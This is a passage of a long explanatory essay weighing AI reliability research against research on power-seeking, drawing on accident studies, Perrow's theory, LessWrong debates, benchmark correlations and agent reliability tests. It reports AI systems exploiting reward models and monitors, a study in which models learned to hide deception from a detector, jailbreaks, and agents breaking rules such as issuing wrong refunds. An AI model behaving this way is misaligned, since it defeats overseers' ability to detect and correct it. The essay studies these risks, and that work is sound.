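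In both crashes the safety feature existed and people failed to use it. Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety research should cover how companies build, test and supervise AI, as well as the system's design. They chose their cases by hand, so the cases can't show how often accidents happen this way. Better software would also have saved both lives, but neither company had it yet. While cars with known weaknesses were on public roads, the people supervising them were the main protection.

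Their third case suggests that the best precaution is sometimes to choose a different task. A cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years on an adviser built with IBM's Watson system. Privacy law kept Watson from using patients' records, so it relied on medical guidelines and journal articles, and its advice was often too general to help. The project closed before any doctor used it with a real patient. IBM had more success using Watson to analyse genetic data, a task that suited machine learning because laboratories record the data in a consistent form.

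### Accidents that no component intends

A company could also test every part of a system, find nothing wrong and still have an accident. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling, make such accidents inevitable in some technologies. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan or cannot see. It is tightly coupled if it has no slack, so that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. Psych Safety's guide to the theory, also titled *Normal Accidents*, explains that "normal" here means inevitable given how the system is built, not frequent.

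Suppose a supermarket chain uses two AI agents, one to forecast demand from recent orders and one to order stock based on the forecasts. A street festival leads to one very large order of milk. The forecasting agent predicts rising demand, the ordering agent buys more, and by the afternoon the warehouses are full of milk that nobody wants. Each agent worked as designed, and testing each on its own would have found no fault. A day's delay between forecast and order would have given someone time to notice the problem.

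Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) applied Perrow's theory to AI in an essay for the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They argue that AI systems are already very complex and will become tightly coupled as more algorithms interact directly. An error that leaves a supermarket with milk to throw away does little harm, but agents connected in the same way to a power grid or a financial market could do much more.

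Perrow thought that safeguards add complexity and can create new kinds of accident, which is a problem for people who want more of them. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that protective measures should loosen the connections between parts. Perrow's theory is also weak as a forecast, because it predicts that a major accident will almost certainly happen if a complex, tightly coupled system runs for long enough, but gives no timescale. Airliners are complex and tightly coupled too, yet regulators have made catastrophic failures of aircraft systems very rare.

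### Overseers that must not fail

Someone who thinks an AI takeover would be far worse than any ordinary accident could accept all this and still put power-seeking first. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) gives that person a reason to care about reliability too. It points out that most plans for making a powerful AI system safe rely on other AI systems to help train or check it, so the plans fail if the main system can exploit weaknesses in those helpers.

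In one common method, developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the main system to get high ratings from it. If the reward model overrates some kinds of bad answer, training will push the main system towards them, even if that system has no plan to deceive anyone. FAR.AI rates the risk of this exploitation as high. It gives the same rating to schemes in which AI helps people judge work that they couldn't check alone. It gives a lower rating to systems that learn by imitating examples, since they have little incentive to exploit a reward model's errors.

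Safety researchers had often assumed that AI would become robust as it became more capable. FAR.AI doubted this because game-playing systems like AlphaZero were highly vulnerable to opponents built to exploit them, even though they played far better than any human. A system's worst-case performance may therefore continue to lag behind its average performance.

Some of this has improved since 2023. Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI told the Seoul workshop that models kept on their developers' own servers had become substantially harder to jailbreak, or trick into breaking their safety rules. Gleave added that his testers now rarely get past all the defences of the leading models of this kind. But they usually find that only one layer of protection holds, and an aircraft whose safety depended on one part would not pass certification, however good that part was.

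At the same meeting, Chris Cundy, also of FAR.AI, described attempts to train models using a detector for signs of deception in their internal states. Raising the penalty for deception mostly taught the models to hide it from the detector, although some settings produced honest work where models had otherwise cheated. This is fairly direct evidence that controlling a deceptive system depends on a monitor that keeps working while the system is, in effect, learning to evade it.

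The argument has limits. Some training methods don't use a separate reward model, so they remove one target, though a company that uses AI to monitor AI still needs a monitor that works. An overseer can also need a different kind of reliability from an ordinary user. A user is better off with an agent that always fails at the same tasks than with one that fails unpredictably. But a monitor that always misses the same trick is worse than one that misses tricks at random, because an agent that discovers the trick can use it every time. FAR.AI therefore gives people who put power-seeking first a good reason to fund work on robustness against an opponent, but a weaker reason to care about ordinary failures, such as an agent mishandling a new date format.

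### Can anyone specify a general-purpose agent?

Aviation's methods depend on engineers knowing what a machine should do and under what conditions. Reliability is classically defined as the probability that a system will perform its intended function without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues concede that AI agents don't yet fit this definition. People disagree about whether an agent has failed when it gets the right result in an unsafe way. Users can ask an agent to do almost anything, so engineers have no fixed list of tasks from which to calculate a failure rate. The websites and software around the agent also keep changing.

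Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues this point in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly whatever a capable person can. Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had said that people worried about human extinction make "one of the dumbest mistakes" when they reject the safety practices of other fields. Achiam wanted hundreds of pages of specifications, with acceptable margins of error for each use of AI.

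Byrnes had worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built parts that had to work first time. They knew what each sensor should measure, how often and how precisely, and they could predict its performance from the properties of its components. Because of this understanding, one of their devices worked near the sun, although nobody could test it there beforehand. He then imagines an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody in 1994 could have specified how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because Amazon had yet to invent it. Such an AGI would be valuable precisely because nobody can write down what it should do.

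Several readers answered that engineers could specify what an AI must not do. One cited the safety theorist Nancy Leveson, whose method starts from the outcomes to avoid and works back to the conditions that make them possible. If lightning would destroy a device, for example, engineers must ensure that the device is never outdoors in a storm. Byrnes had anticipated part of this answer, arguing that a clever agent will find loopholes in any list of prohibitions that it follows to the letter. If the agent can be trusted to follow the spirit, a single instruction not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages of prohibitions.

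Another reader proposed making AI extremely reliable at narrow tasks first, just as car makers make cars reliable without being able to solve every traffic problem. Byrnes replied that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and useless at high speed in cold rain. Test results carry over to new conditions only if engineers understand the machine well enough to predict how it will behave there.

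A third suggestion was redundancy. If 99.9% of the AI systems in a data centre behave well, perhaps they can keep the rest in check, just as institutions can be reliable even when the people in them are not. But the FAA's rule about shared causes applies here, because if the systems are copies of one model, a thousand of them may offer little more protection than one.

For agents with a limited job, the engineers have the stronger argument. An airline can forbid its customer-service agent to refund more than $500 without a supervisor's approval, and a simple separate program can enforce the limit without anyone understanding the model. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a program a guard and compare it to a nuclear reactor's protection system, which can keep the core within safe limits by measuring a few things such as temperature and pressure. Their *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering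 Approach* (2025) argues that the aim should be the safe use of AI rather than "safe AI". In 2024 they also reported that the company and government safety frameworks they had examined did not mention this kind of protection and relied instead on trying to provoke bad behaviour and then adjusting the model.

Byrnes's objection holds for an agent free to run a company for years, because no list of hazards would be complete and a guard can enforce only the limits that somebody thought of. But he still calls engineering standards the "bare minimum" for a system that has to work the first time, and suspects that a usable specification would describe the AI's motives more than its actions. He complains that companies are racing to build AGI without the understanding that those standards require. A regulator would ground an aircraft if its maker could not explain what it would do in flight.

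Expensive procedures can also do harm where they don't fit. A commenter on an earlier LessWrong discussion, *High Reliability Orgs and AI Companies*, predicted that most lessons from aviation and medicine would not transfer to AI research, because checklists suit work that people already understand well. Staff who have to follow pointless rules get used to breaking them. The commenter made an exception for a culture of reporting problems freely. A company can start building that culture without a complete specification, by noticing that an agent almost deleted the wrong database, finding out why, and telling others who use the same model.

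## The objection that reliability research speeds up AI deployment

Some researchers doubt that work on reliability makes the world much safer. If a company is holding back an AI system because it is unreliable, research that fixes the problem will bring the release forward and may lead to far wider use. Each system would then fail less often, but there could be more accidents in total, and advanced AI could arrive before people have prepared for it.

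### A fixed bar or a total score

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, raised this objection to research on distributional shift, which aims to make AI cope with conditions that differ from its training. Critch rated areas of AI research by how much contributing to them, or learning from them, might reduce existential risk. He predicted that companies would mostly use progress in this area to deploy more AI more quickly. He also complained that researchers in the area seldom think at length about how society works, and so fail to see the consequences of the technologies they help build.

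Christiano replied in a comment on the post that Critch seemed to assume a company releases a technology once its reliability reaches a fixed level. On that assumption, research changes the release date but not how reliable the product is at release. Christiano found it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. In his example, a company releases a system when its reliability and speed add up to a certain total.

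Suppose a system scores 40 for reliability, its score rises by 5 points a year, and the company developing it will release it when the score reaches 50. The company will release it in two years. If a research breakthrough adds 6 points today, the company will release it in less than ten months, and its reliability on release day will still be 50.

A company that follows Christiano's rule might wait for the two scores to total 100. Without the breakthrough, that also takes two years. With it, the company releases after about 17 months, with a reliability of 53 and a speed of 47. Half of the breakthrough goes into the product and half into an earlier release. But if speed had already stopped improving at 50, the company would be waiting only for reliability and both rules would give the same result, so Critch is right wherever reliability is the only thing delaying release.

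Critch confirmed that this was more or less his assumption. He thought reliability dominated decisions about real-world technology so much that treating it as the only factor seemed roughly correct. In his view, progress on robustness therefore "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time".

Critch didn't want people to fear robustness research for speeding up AI, and he would have opposed keeping the subject off the forum. He thought that contributions to it had little direct value for humanity's long-term fate, but that learning about it was a very good education for people who want to reduce existential risk. It could eventually help them work out, for example, whether an operation that was safe a thousand times in a controlled setting would be safe a million times in a changing one. Christiano answered that this is basically the goal of robustness research, and that Critch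 seemed to regard it as the easy part of the problem. Many people have the opposite intuition and expect much of the harm from AI to come from behaviour that its developers would have recognised as a problem if they had seen it during training.

Critch was not arguing for putting power-seeking first either. In the same post he called contributions to AI alignment generally unhelpful for existential safety. He explained in the comments that he worried most about disasters not caused by a single system whose objectives conflict with those of its users or creators. He wanted researchers to build AI that fits into society by being transparent and visibly fair. Anyone who adopts his reasons for doubting reliability research will have to consider his doubts about alignment research too.

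### Twenty accidents or thirty

Christiano suspected that his disagreement with Critch was mostly about the size of various risks. The number of accidents depends on both the failure rate and how many systems are in use. If companies use 1,000 AI systems and 2% of them cause an accident each year, there are 20 accidents a year. If research then halves the failure rate to 1% and companies respond by using 3,000 systems, there are 30.

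The number of accidents is the number of deployments multiplied by the failure rate. If research reduces the failure rate to a fraction *f* of what it was, and deployments grow *m* times, the number of accidents changes by a factor of *m* × *f*. It returns to its original level when *m* = 1/*f*. For example, if research cuts the failure rate to a tenth, deployments have to grow tenfold before the gain disappears.

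If the number of deployments is proportional to *p*^(−*e*), where *p* is the failure rate and *e* is how strongly companies respond to changes in it, then the number of accidents is proportional to *p*^(1−*e*). A lower failure rate therefore leads to more accidents only if *e* is greater than 1. In the example, *e* is about 1.6.

This calculation treats all accidents as equally bad. A hospital that has used AI to write appointment letters may let it suggest drug doses once the system is more reliable. If the average accident becomes twice as harmful, halving the failure rate does not reduce the total harm, even if the number of deployments stays the same.

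It also leaves out whatever the AI replaced. Suppose each of the 2,000 new systems takes over a job from people, who caused an accident in 3% of those jobs each year. Before the change, there were 80 accidents a year, 20 involving AI and 60 involving people. Afterwards there are 30, all involving AI, so the public is much safer even though AI causes more accidents. In this example, the expansion reduces the total if people had accidents in more than 0.5% of the jobs each year. Below that rate, the critics of reliability research would be right that the expansion increases total accidents.

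### What companies have done

The value of *e* is a question of fact, and a few well-known cases provide only limited evidence about it. In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the journalist Connie Loizos interviewed the company's head, Sam Altman. According to *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, she asked him about reports that Google had told its staff its technology was too imperfect to release and could harm the company's reputation. Altman said ChatGPT was also "very weak and imperfect", but he thought it better to release such a system early and improve it step by step, so that society could adapt while the stakes were low.

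Concern about reliability seems to have delayed Google but not OpenAI. Altman also said that the model behind ChatGPT had been available to software developers for about ten months before OpenAI built a chat interface for it, and that he had expected somebody else to build one. In that case, a more convenient product brought the technology to the public, not a new model. Yet he also said that OpenAI would release its next model, GPT-4, only when it was confident of doing so safely and responsibly, which sounds like a standard that a system has to meet before release.

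The cases from older technologies are just as mixed. Uber and Tesla had cars on public roads despite known weaknesses, while the cancer centre in Houston never used its Watson adviser in patient care. The reliability required before deployment evidently varies with the company and the use. Measuring how reliability affects deployment would require comparing customers' use of a system before and after a known drop in its failure rate, while its price and other abilities stayed the same.

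If products are always released at a fixed level of reliability, as in Critch's model, the way to make them safer is to raise that level. The minimum standards that the Princeton group proposed for AI agents would raise it, as would a regulator with the FAA's powers. Research would still matter, because a regulator can hardly demand a level of safety that no engineer knows how to reach. The limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours was realistic only because engineers had ways of meeting it.

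Reliability research can also improve systems that are already in use. A fix that makes such a system fail less often cannot speed up its release, but it may attract more customers.

### Capability externalities

A capability externality is the extent to which research meant to improve safety also makes AI systems more capable in general. Altman said in the interview that people talk about capability and alignment research as if they were unrelated, but that "they're almost the same thing" and progress on each had helped the other. LessWrong readers then argued at length about what safety researchers should do if he was right.

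One commenter, who had done early work on training AI from human feedback, argued that Altman's remark was no reason for reassurance. In the commenter's view, what matters is how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of capability, and reaching that level sooner doesn't help. But the commenter also disagreed that safety researchers should avoid any work that makes AI more capable. The main examples of such work were robustness and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people rate highly. The commenter thought that avoiding it would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

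The commenter supported this with rough guesses. If a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and paid no attention to externalities, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. Even if another tenth joined the field to work directly on capability, progress would be only about 3% faster, because adding researchers tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power.

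A second commenter defended the rule that safety researchers should keep capability externalities to a minimum. Plenty of topics meet this standard, including most research on adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause errors. The commenter agreed that the real aim is a good ratio of safety to capability, but argued that researchers who judge this ratio case by case will often judge it badly, because they have strong incentives to build impressive models and can easily convince themselves that doing so is justified. The commenter's example was InstructGPT, a language model that an alignment team at OpenAI had trained with RLHF. In the commenter's view, InstructGPT caused ChatGPT to arrive far earlier than it otherwise would have, which drew billions of dollars into the race for more advanced AI.

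The first commenter answered that ten units of safety with one unit of capability are better than one unit of safety with none. On this view, a project's value is its safety progress minus *X* times the acceleration it causes, where *X* is the harm per unit of acceleration. The larger project is worth 10 − *X* and the smaller one is worth 1, so the larger one is better if *X* is less than 9. Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, an undated note for people seeking research funding, sets a similar test. It asks for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general, so the work may still speed up AI somewhat.

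Estimates of the acceleration vary widely. Christiano has guessed that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. A critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had an effect equivalent to about $10 billion in extra capability research, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. They differ mainly because Christiano assumes that other people would soon have done the same work anyway, and the critic does not.

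The two commenters also meant different things by capability. The first counted anything that makes AI products more valuable, so any research that makes practical systems more robust has an externality almost by definition. The second counted only general abilities such as reasoning, planning and prediction. The second commenter accepted that companies are more likely to deploy a system that seems safe, but considered this effect very small compared with working on capability directly. Critch's objection is about deployment, so the second commenter's rule doesn't answer it. For example, a company may need a technique that stops an agent from deleting the wrong files before it can sell the agent, even if the technique doesn't improve the agent's reasoning.

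### A test for safety benchmarks

Anyone who wants to limit capability externalities needs a way to tell safety from capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for one in the results of existing benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models. Their title is a name for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. For language models, the procedure had four steps:

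1. They gathered the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They put all twelve tests on a common scale and looked for the weighted combination on which the models differed most, a technique called principal component analysis. This one combination captured about 71% of the variation among the models. A model's value on it became its capability score.
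3. They ran the same models on each safety benchmark and arranged the results so that a higher number always meant a safer model.
4. They calculated how closely the ranking of the models by safety matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, 0% that they have no consistent relation, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

Pairs of general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%. If a safety benchmark correlates that highly with ability tests, researchers learn little from it beyond what an ordinary ability test would show. Ren and colleagues regarded any correlation below 40% as low. For models that classify images, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

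| Area | Measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | MT-Bench, in which an AI grades conversations | 78.7% |
| Alignment | Chatbot Arena, in which users choose between two answers | 62.1% |
| Calibration | Brier score | 95.5% |
| Calibration | Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% |
| Robustness | ANLI, questions chosen because they fooled older models | 81.5% |
| Robustness | AdvGLUE, questions with typos, rewording and distractions | 65.5% |
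| Robustness | AdvGLUE++, a version with stronger attacks | 45.8% |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks generated by two automated methods | −42.8% and −28.4% |
| Robustness (images) | ImageNet-A, natural photographs that are hard to classify | 97.9% |
| Robustness (images) | Pictures altered by small, calculated changes | −41.8% |

The results don't follow the usual division between alignment and reliability. Scores on both alignment measures rose with capability, as did scores on two question sets that researchers use to study scalable oversight, with correlations of 77.7% and 88.8%. Resistance to jailbreaks fell slightly as models became more capable, but this may be due to chance. With only 26 models, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least about 40%, positive or negative, roughly one time in twenty.

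Some of the evidence also supports people who put power-seeking first. In a set of text adventure games used to measure power-seeking, more capable models tended to do somewhat worse on this measure, with a correlation of −46.1%. The differences between models were small, but the result gives no reason to expect that greater capability will remove power-seeking.

Two measures of the same property can also give opposite results. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error. For a simple right-or-wrong question, that term is the chance of being right multiplied by the chance of being wrong, which gives 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for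 the second. Lower is better, so the first model appears better calibrated when it is only more accurate. The root-mean-square calibration error leaves this term out, which explains its low correlation.

The same problem affects AdvGLUE, the measure in the table that comes closest to everyday robustness. Models that do well on the ordinary version of its questions tend to do well on the altered ones. Suppose rewording the questions lowers a strong model's accuracy from 90% to 72% and a weak one's from 60% to 48%. The strong model still scores higher on the reworded questions, but both have lost a fifth of their accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing accuracy on the reworded questions by accuracy on the originals, which gives 0.8 in both cases. Ren and colleagues mention that early research on corrupted images also used measures that adjusted for differences in capability,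 and that later researchers gradually stopped using them.

### What the correlations can show

A high correlation means that more capable models score better on a safety benchmark. It doesn't show that working on the benchmark makes models more capable, and Critch's objection depends on an effect in that direction. Ren and colleagues also didn't look at when companies release products. A company could well release a chatbot sooner because it is harder to jailbreak, even though resistance to jailbreaks passed their test easily.

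The study is more useful for deciding which problems safety researchers can leave to AI companies. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to work on flaws that will remain as models grow, since companies will fix the rest in the course of making models more capable. This agrees with DeepMind's view that better capabilities are a remedy for mistakes that come from a lack of ability. But Ren and colleagues also warn that making models more capable doesn't reduce risk overall. The models that did best on general tests also knew the most about biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

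The study tested models that are now old, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral, and later results differ in part. Pelrine reported progress against jailbreaks in 2026, which suggests that the slight decline Ren and colleagues found was not inevitable and that developers can improve this kind of robustness when they work on it. Agent tests by Rabanser and colleagues, also from 2026, support the decision to measure reliability separately from capability, because reliability improved far less than accuracy. Ren and colleagues had expected such changes and recommended repeating the comparison whenever training methods change.

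### Alignment research has the same effect

If a tendency to speed up AI were a reason to drop reliability research, it would also be a reason to drop much alignment research. *Defining alignment research* (Ngo, 2024) lists several examples. RLHF makes language models both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently. Methods for supervising AI on work that people can't check alone will probably become important for producing training data. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can help people both inspect the model and get more capable behaviour out of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept some of its theoretical work on agents secret because it feared that the results might advance capability.

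Ngo concludes that sorting research by its effects is very difficult, because important discoveries often turn out to be useful in unexpected fields and safety researchers disagree about which effects are good. He adds that most machine-learning research belongs in neither category, because it improves performance on a narrow task and is unlikely to generalise far.

*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an essay mainly for capabilities researchers, presents the overlap between the two fields as an attraction. It lists adversarial robustness, factual accuracy and human feedback among the topics that serve both purposes, and mentions as one benefit that alignment work can enable product launches. Critch would see such launches as the main effect of the research, and as a poor reason for someone worried about existential risk to do it.

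The objection is therefore not a reason to favour either reliability research or power-seeking research, because both include some projects that would help a company sell its next product and some that would not.

### Failures that customers never see

Ngo suggests judging research partly by whether it deals with the worst case, instead of by the usual categories. Most machine-learning research improves average performance, whereas safety researchers mainly want to prevent rare and serious misbehaviour. He compares this to computer security. Ideally all software engineers would build secure systems, but security takes different skills and seldom happens unless it is some team's main job. Companies are under constant pressure to give up some worst-case performance for a better average.

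Some people expect the market to deal with unreliable AI, because a model that misbehaves in many settings is a bad product. This is plausible for failures that customers notice, but much less so for disasters that are rare and mostly hurt other people. Suppose a company worth $200 million sells an agent that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. But the company can lose at most the $200 million it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $200,000 a year. It therefore has no financial reason to spend $1 million a year on removing the danger, even though doing so would prevent $10 million a year in expected damage.

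Rare failures also weaken Critch's argument, because a company can wait for better reliability only if it can detect the improvement. If an agent has a fault that causes a serious accident once in a million tasks, a company that tries the agent on 1,000 tasks has a 99.9% chance of never encountering the fault, so it will release the agent on the same day whether or not researchers have removed the fault. If customers then give the agent ten million tasks a year, removing the fault prevents about ten serious accidents a year without bringing the release forward.

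Critch's objection is most convincing for research that raises average reliability, which companies can measure and customers will pay for. Companies would probably do much of that work anyway. The objection does not apply to research on rare failures as long as nobody demands evidence about those failures before a release. If a regulator did demand it, the research would speed up releases, but only of systems that had met the regulator's standard.

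### The doomed climber

According to a more radical argument, safety measures can be harmful even if they don't speed anything up. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, a philosophy paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, begins with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. It would be wrong to give it to her, because she may only break a few bones if she falls now but may die if she falls from higher up.

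The corresponding argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen at some point. By a failure, Cappelen and colleagues mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the time of the first failure.
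4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a philosophical puzzle, in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is very hard to believe. They don't extend the argument to sterilising surgical instruments or checking aircraft, since those precautions don't obviously make the instruments or aircraft more dangerous over time.

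Critch objects that reliability research speeds up deployment, whereas Cappelen and colleagues object that safety measures delay failure. Pointing out that safety measures will make disasters less frequent doesn't answer Cappelen and colleagues, because less frequent disasters mean a longer wait for the next one, and AI will have become more powerful in the meantime.

An optimist could reject the first premise. If the chance of a failure is 1% this year and halves every year after that, the chance that one will ever happen is less than 2%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so steadily. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices, such as the programmers who write the safety code or the switch that cuts the power. Near-perfect safety also takes very fine control, which causing damage doesn't require. And if AI helps with safety as much as it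 adds to the danger, the balance between the two will fluctuate, and a single bad moment may be enough to cause a failure. If such weaknesses kept the risk from ever falling below 0.1% a year, the chance of a failure within a thousand years would be at least 63%. But a thousand years is a long time, and the benefits of AI over those centuries would also matter.

The third premise draws attention to the first failure and away from later ones. A climber who breaks an ankle at four feet may give up climbing, but AI companies might not stop after their first disaster. Suppose that without safety measures a failure kills 10,000 people five years from now, development continues, and a second failure kills a million people fifteen years after the first. If safety measures would have prevented only the first failure, then withholding them leads to 10,000 more deaths and no benefit. Withholding safety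 measures makes sense only if the early disaster leads people to stop, or teaches them something they could not have learned with less harm. Cappelen and colleagues discuss objections of this general type as "holism", and maintain that all the main replies to their argument face serious difficulties.

They also concede in a footnote that if there is a limit to how bad a fall can be, the argument applies only until the climber reaches the height at which a fall is fatal. Above that height, more chalk can still delay a fall but can't make it worse. They doubt that the harm from AI has such a limit, because AI could do worse things than kill everyone. But someone who mainly fears human extinction, and thinks that AI will soon be able to cause it, should expect the argument to stop applying soon.

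The objection applies as much to research that keeps AI from seeking power as to research that keeps it from making mistakes, because Cappelen and colleagues count a disaster as a failure whether it is intentional or accidental. Some safety measures are also more like a net than chalk, because they limit the damage from a fall without helping anyone to climb. Examples are a guard program that caps an agent's refunds at $500 and a day's delay between a forecast and the order that depends on it. Cappelen and colleagues treat such measures as a separate reply, on which a failure will come but need not be worse when AI is more powerful.

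## Do AI agents become more reliable as they become more capable?

Google DeepMind's researchers list greater capability first among their remedies for AI mistakes. If that remedy works on its own, safety researchers lose little by setting reliability aside, because companies already make their models as capable as they can. Tests from 2026 only partly support the idea that greater capability makes agents more reliable. Newer agents break fewer rules and estimate more accurately how often they succeed, but they have improved much less at getting the same result when they repeat a task.

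### Fifteen models, five attempts at each task

Rabanser and colleagues presented the final version of their reliability study at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash).

Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA consists of questions that most people can answer, given time, with a web browser and a few files. The Princeton group used 165 of them. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent handles customer service by talking to a simulated customer, consulting a database, and changing bookings or issuing refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used only the remaining 26.

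Every agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers then repeated the tests after rewriting the instructions with typos and abbreviations, causing errors such as timeouts in about a fifth of the agents' tool calls, and changing the format of dates and database fields. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model checked the records for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a skipped identity check.

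| Measure | Question it answers | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Does the agent get the same result on every attempt? | Low for all models, little improvement |
| Prompt robustness | Does it cope when the user rewords the request? | Modest improvement, large differences between models |
| Fault and environment robustness | Does it cope with broken tools and new data formats? | Already close to the maximum for most models |
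| Calibration | Does its confidence match its success rate? | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | Is it more confident when it is right than when it is wrong? | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Compliance | Does it keep to the rules? | Far fewer violations |

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the two years. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that steady behaviour is easier at a customer service desk, where the set of actions is fixed, than on the open web.

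An agent can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, the ability to tell which tasks it will get right and which it will fail. If it gets 70 out of 100 tasks right and reports 70% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. On GAIA, newer models became better at estimating their overall success rate without becoming better at spotting the tasks they would fail. On τ-bench, every agent was badly overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had begun to improve.

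The fall in rule-breaking is good news because the rules cover destructive actions such as cancelling a booking the customer wanted to keep. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and serious violations were rare.

Larger models had no advantage in consistency, and smaller ones often did as well or better. Rabanser and colleagues think this may be because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and so varies more from run to run. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action each time, but in a different order. The difference in order may not matter to a customer who gets the right refund, but it makes the agent's work harder to audit.

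The study has weaknesses that could distort the overall trend in either direction. Most models were already near the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so that part of the score had little room to rise. The predictability part, however, is a Brier score, which also rewards accuracy. That should have made reliability seem to keep pace with accuracy, but reliability still fell behind. The researchers tried only one set of supporting software on each benchmark and used only 26 airline tasks. Where possible, they also turned off the deliberate randomness in models' answers, which may have made agents look more consistent than they are in normal use.

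### How the consistency score treats improvement

An agent with a success rate of *p* on a task has a consistency of (2*p* − 1)² on that task. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times in five scores 0.04. An agent that always fails scores 1, the maximum.

If last year's agent failed a task every time and this year's completes it four times in five, consistency on that task has fallen from 1 to 0.36, although almost any user would prefer the new agent. Any task that a model learns gradually goes through a stage where the model succeeds only some of the time. Average consistency can therefore stay flat for years while agents improve, because as they become dependable on some tasks, they start to succeed occasionally on harder ones.

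Flat consistency is thus poor evidence that agents aren't becoming more useful, but it still matters for safety. No company would put an agent that always fails in charge of refunds, but it might well be tempted to use one that works four times in five. It would then have to catch the remaining failures before customers did.

### The objection that capability is enough

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, so there is no point in measuring reliability separately. They agree that a model that is right 100% of the time would also be perfectly consistent and could safely report complete confidence. But they call the argument "practically vacuous" because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder ones. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can still differ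 in consistency, and engineers can debug or work around only the failures that repeat.

Greater capability guarantees high consistency only once accuracy is very high. Under the consistency formula, an agent with average accuracy *a* is least consistent when it has the same chance of success on every task, and its consistency is then (2*a* − 1)². The lowest possible score is therefore 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

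The point about harder benchmarks is less convincing. Researchers make their tests harder because the old ones no longer separate the best models, but the invoices a firm files with an agent don't get harder each year. For a fixed job, accuracy may well rise enough that such differences in consistency hardly matter. Even then, consistency measures only whether the agent succeeds, and an agent that files 99.9% of invoices correctly could still do something terrible with one of the rest.

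### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele and colleagues, most of them connected with Anthropic, asked a related question in *The Hot Mess of AI*. When a very capable AI fails, will it be because it consistently pursues the wrong goal, or because it does things that serve no goal at all? They split a model's error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average behaviour and the correct behaviour. Variance is how much its individual attempts vary around that average. If the answer to a question is C and the model always picks B, its error is all bias, whereas if it picks A, B and D about equally often, much of its error is variance. Error incoherence is the fraction of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 when the model makes the same errors every time and 1 when its errors are entirely random.

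The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all current in mid-2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, software bugs to fix, and questions about safety, such as how a model would react to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. They also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve, as a simple stand-in for an AI pursuing a goal.

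Their firmest result is that the more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Because long reasoning usually means a hard question, they also split answers to the same question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was much more incoherent, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

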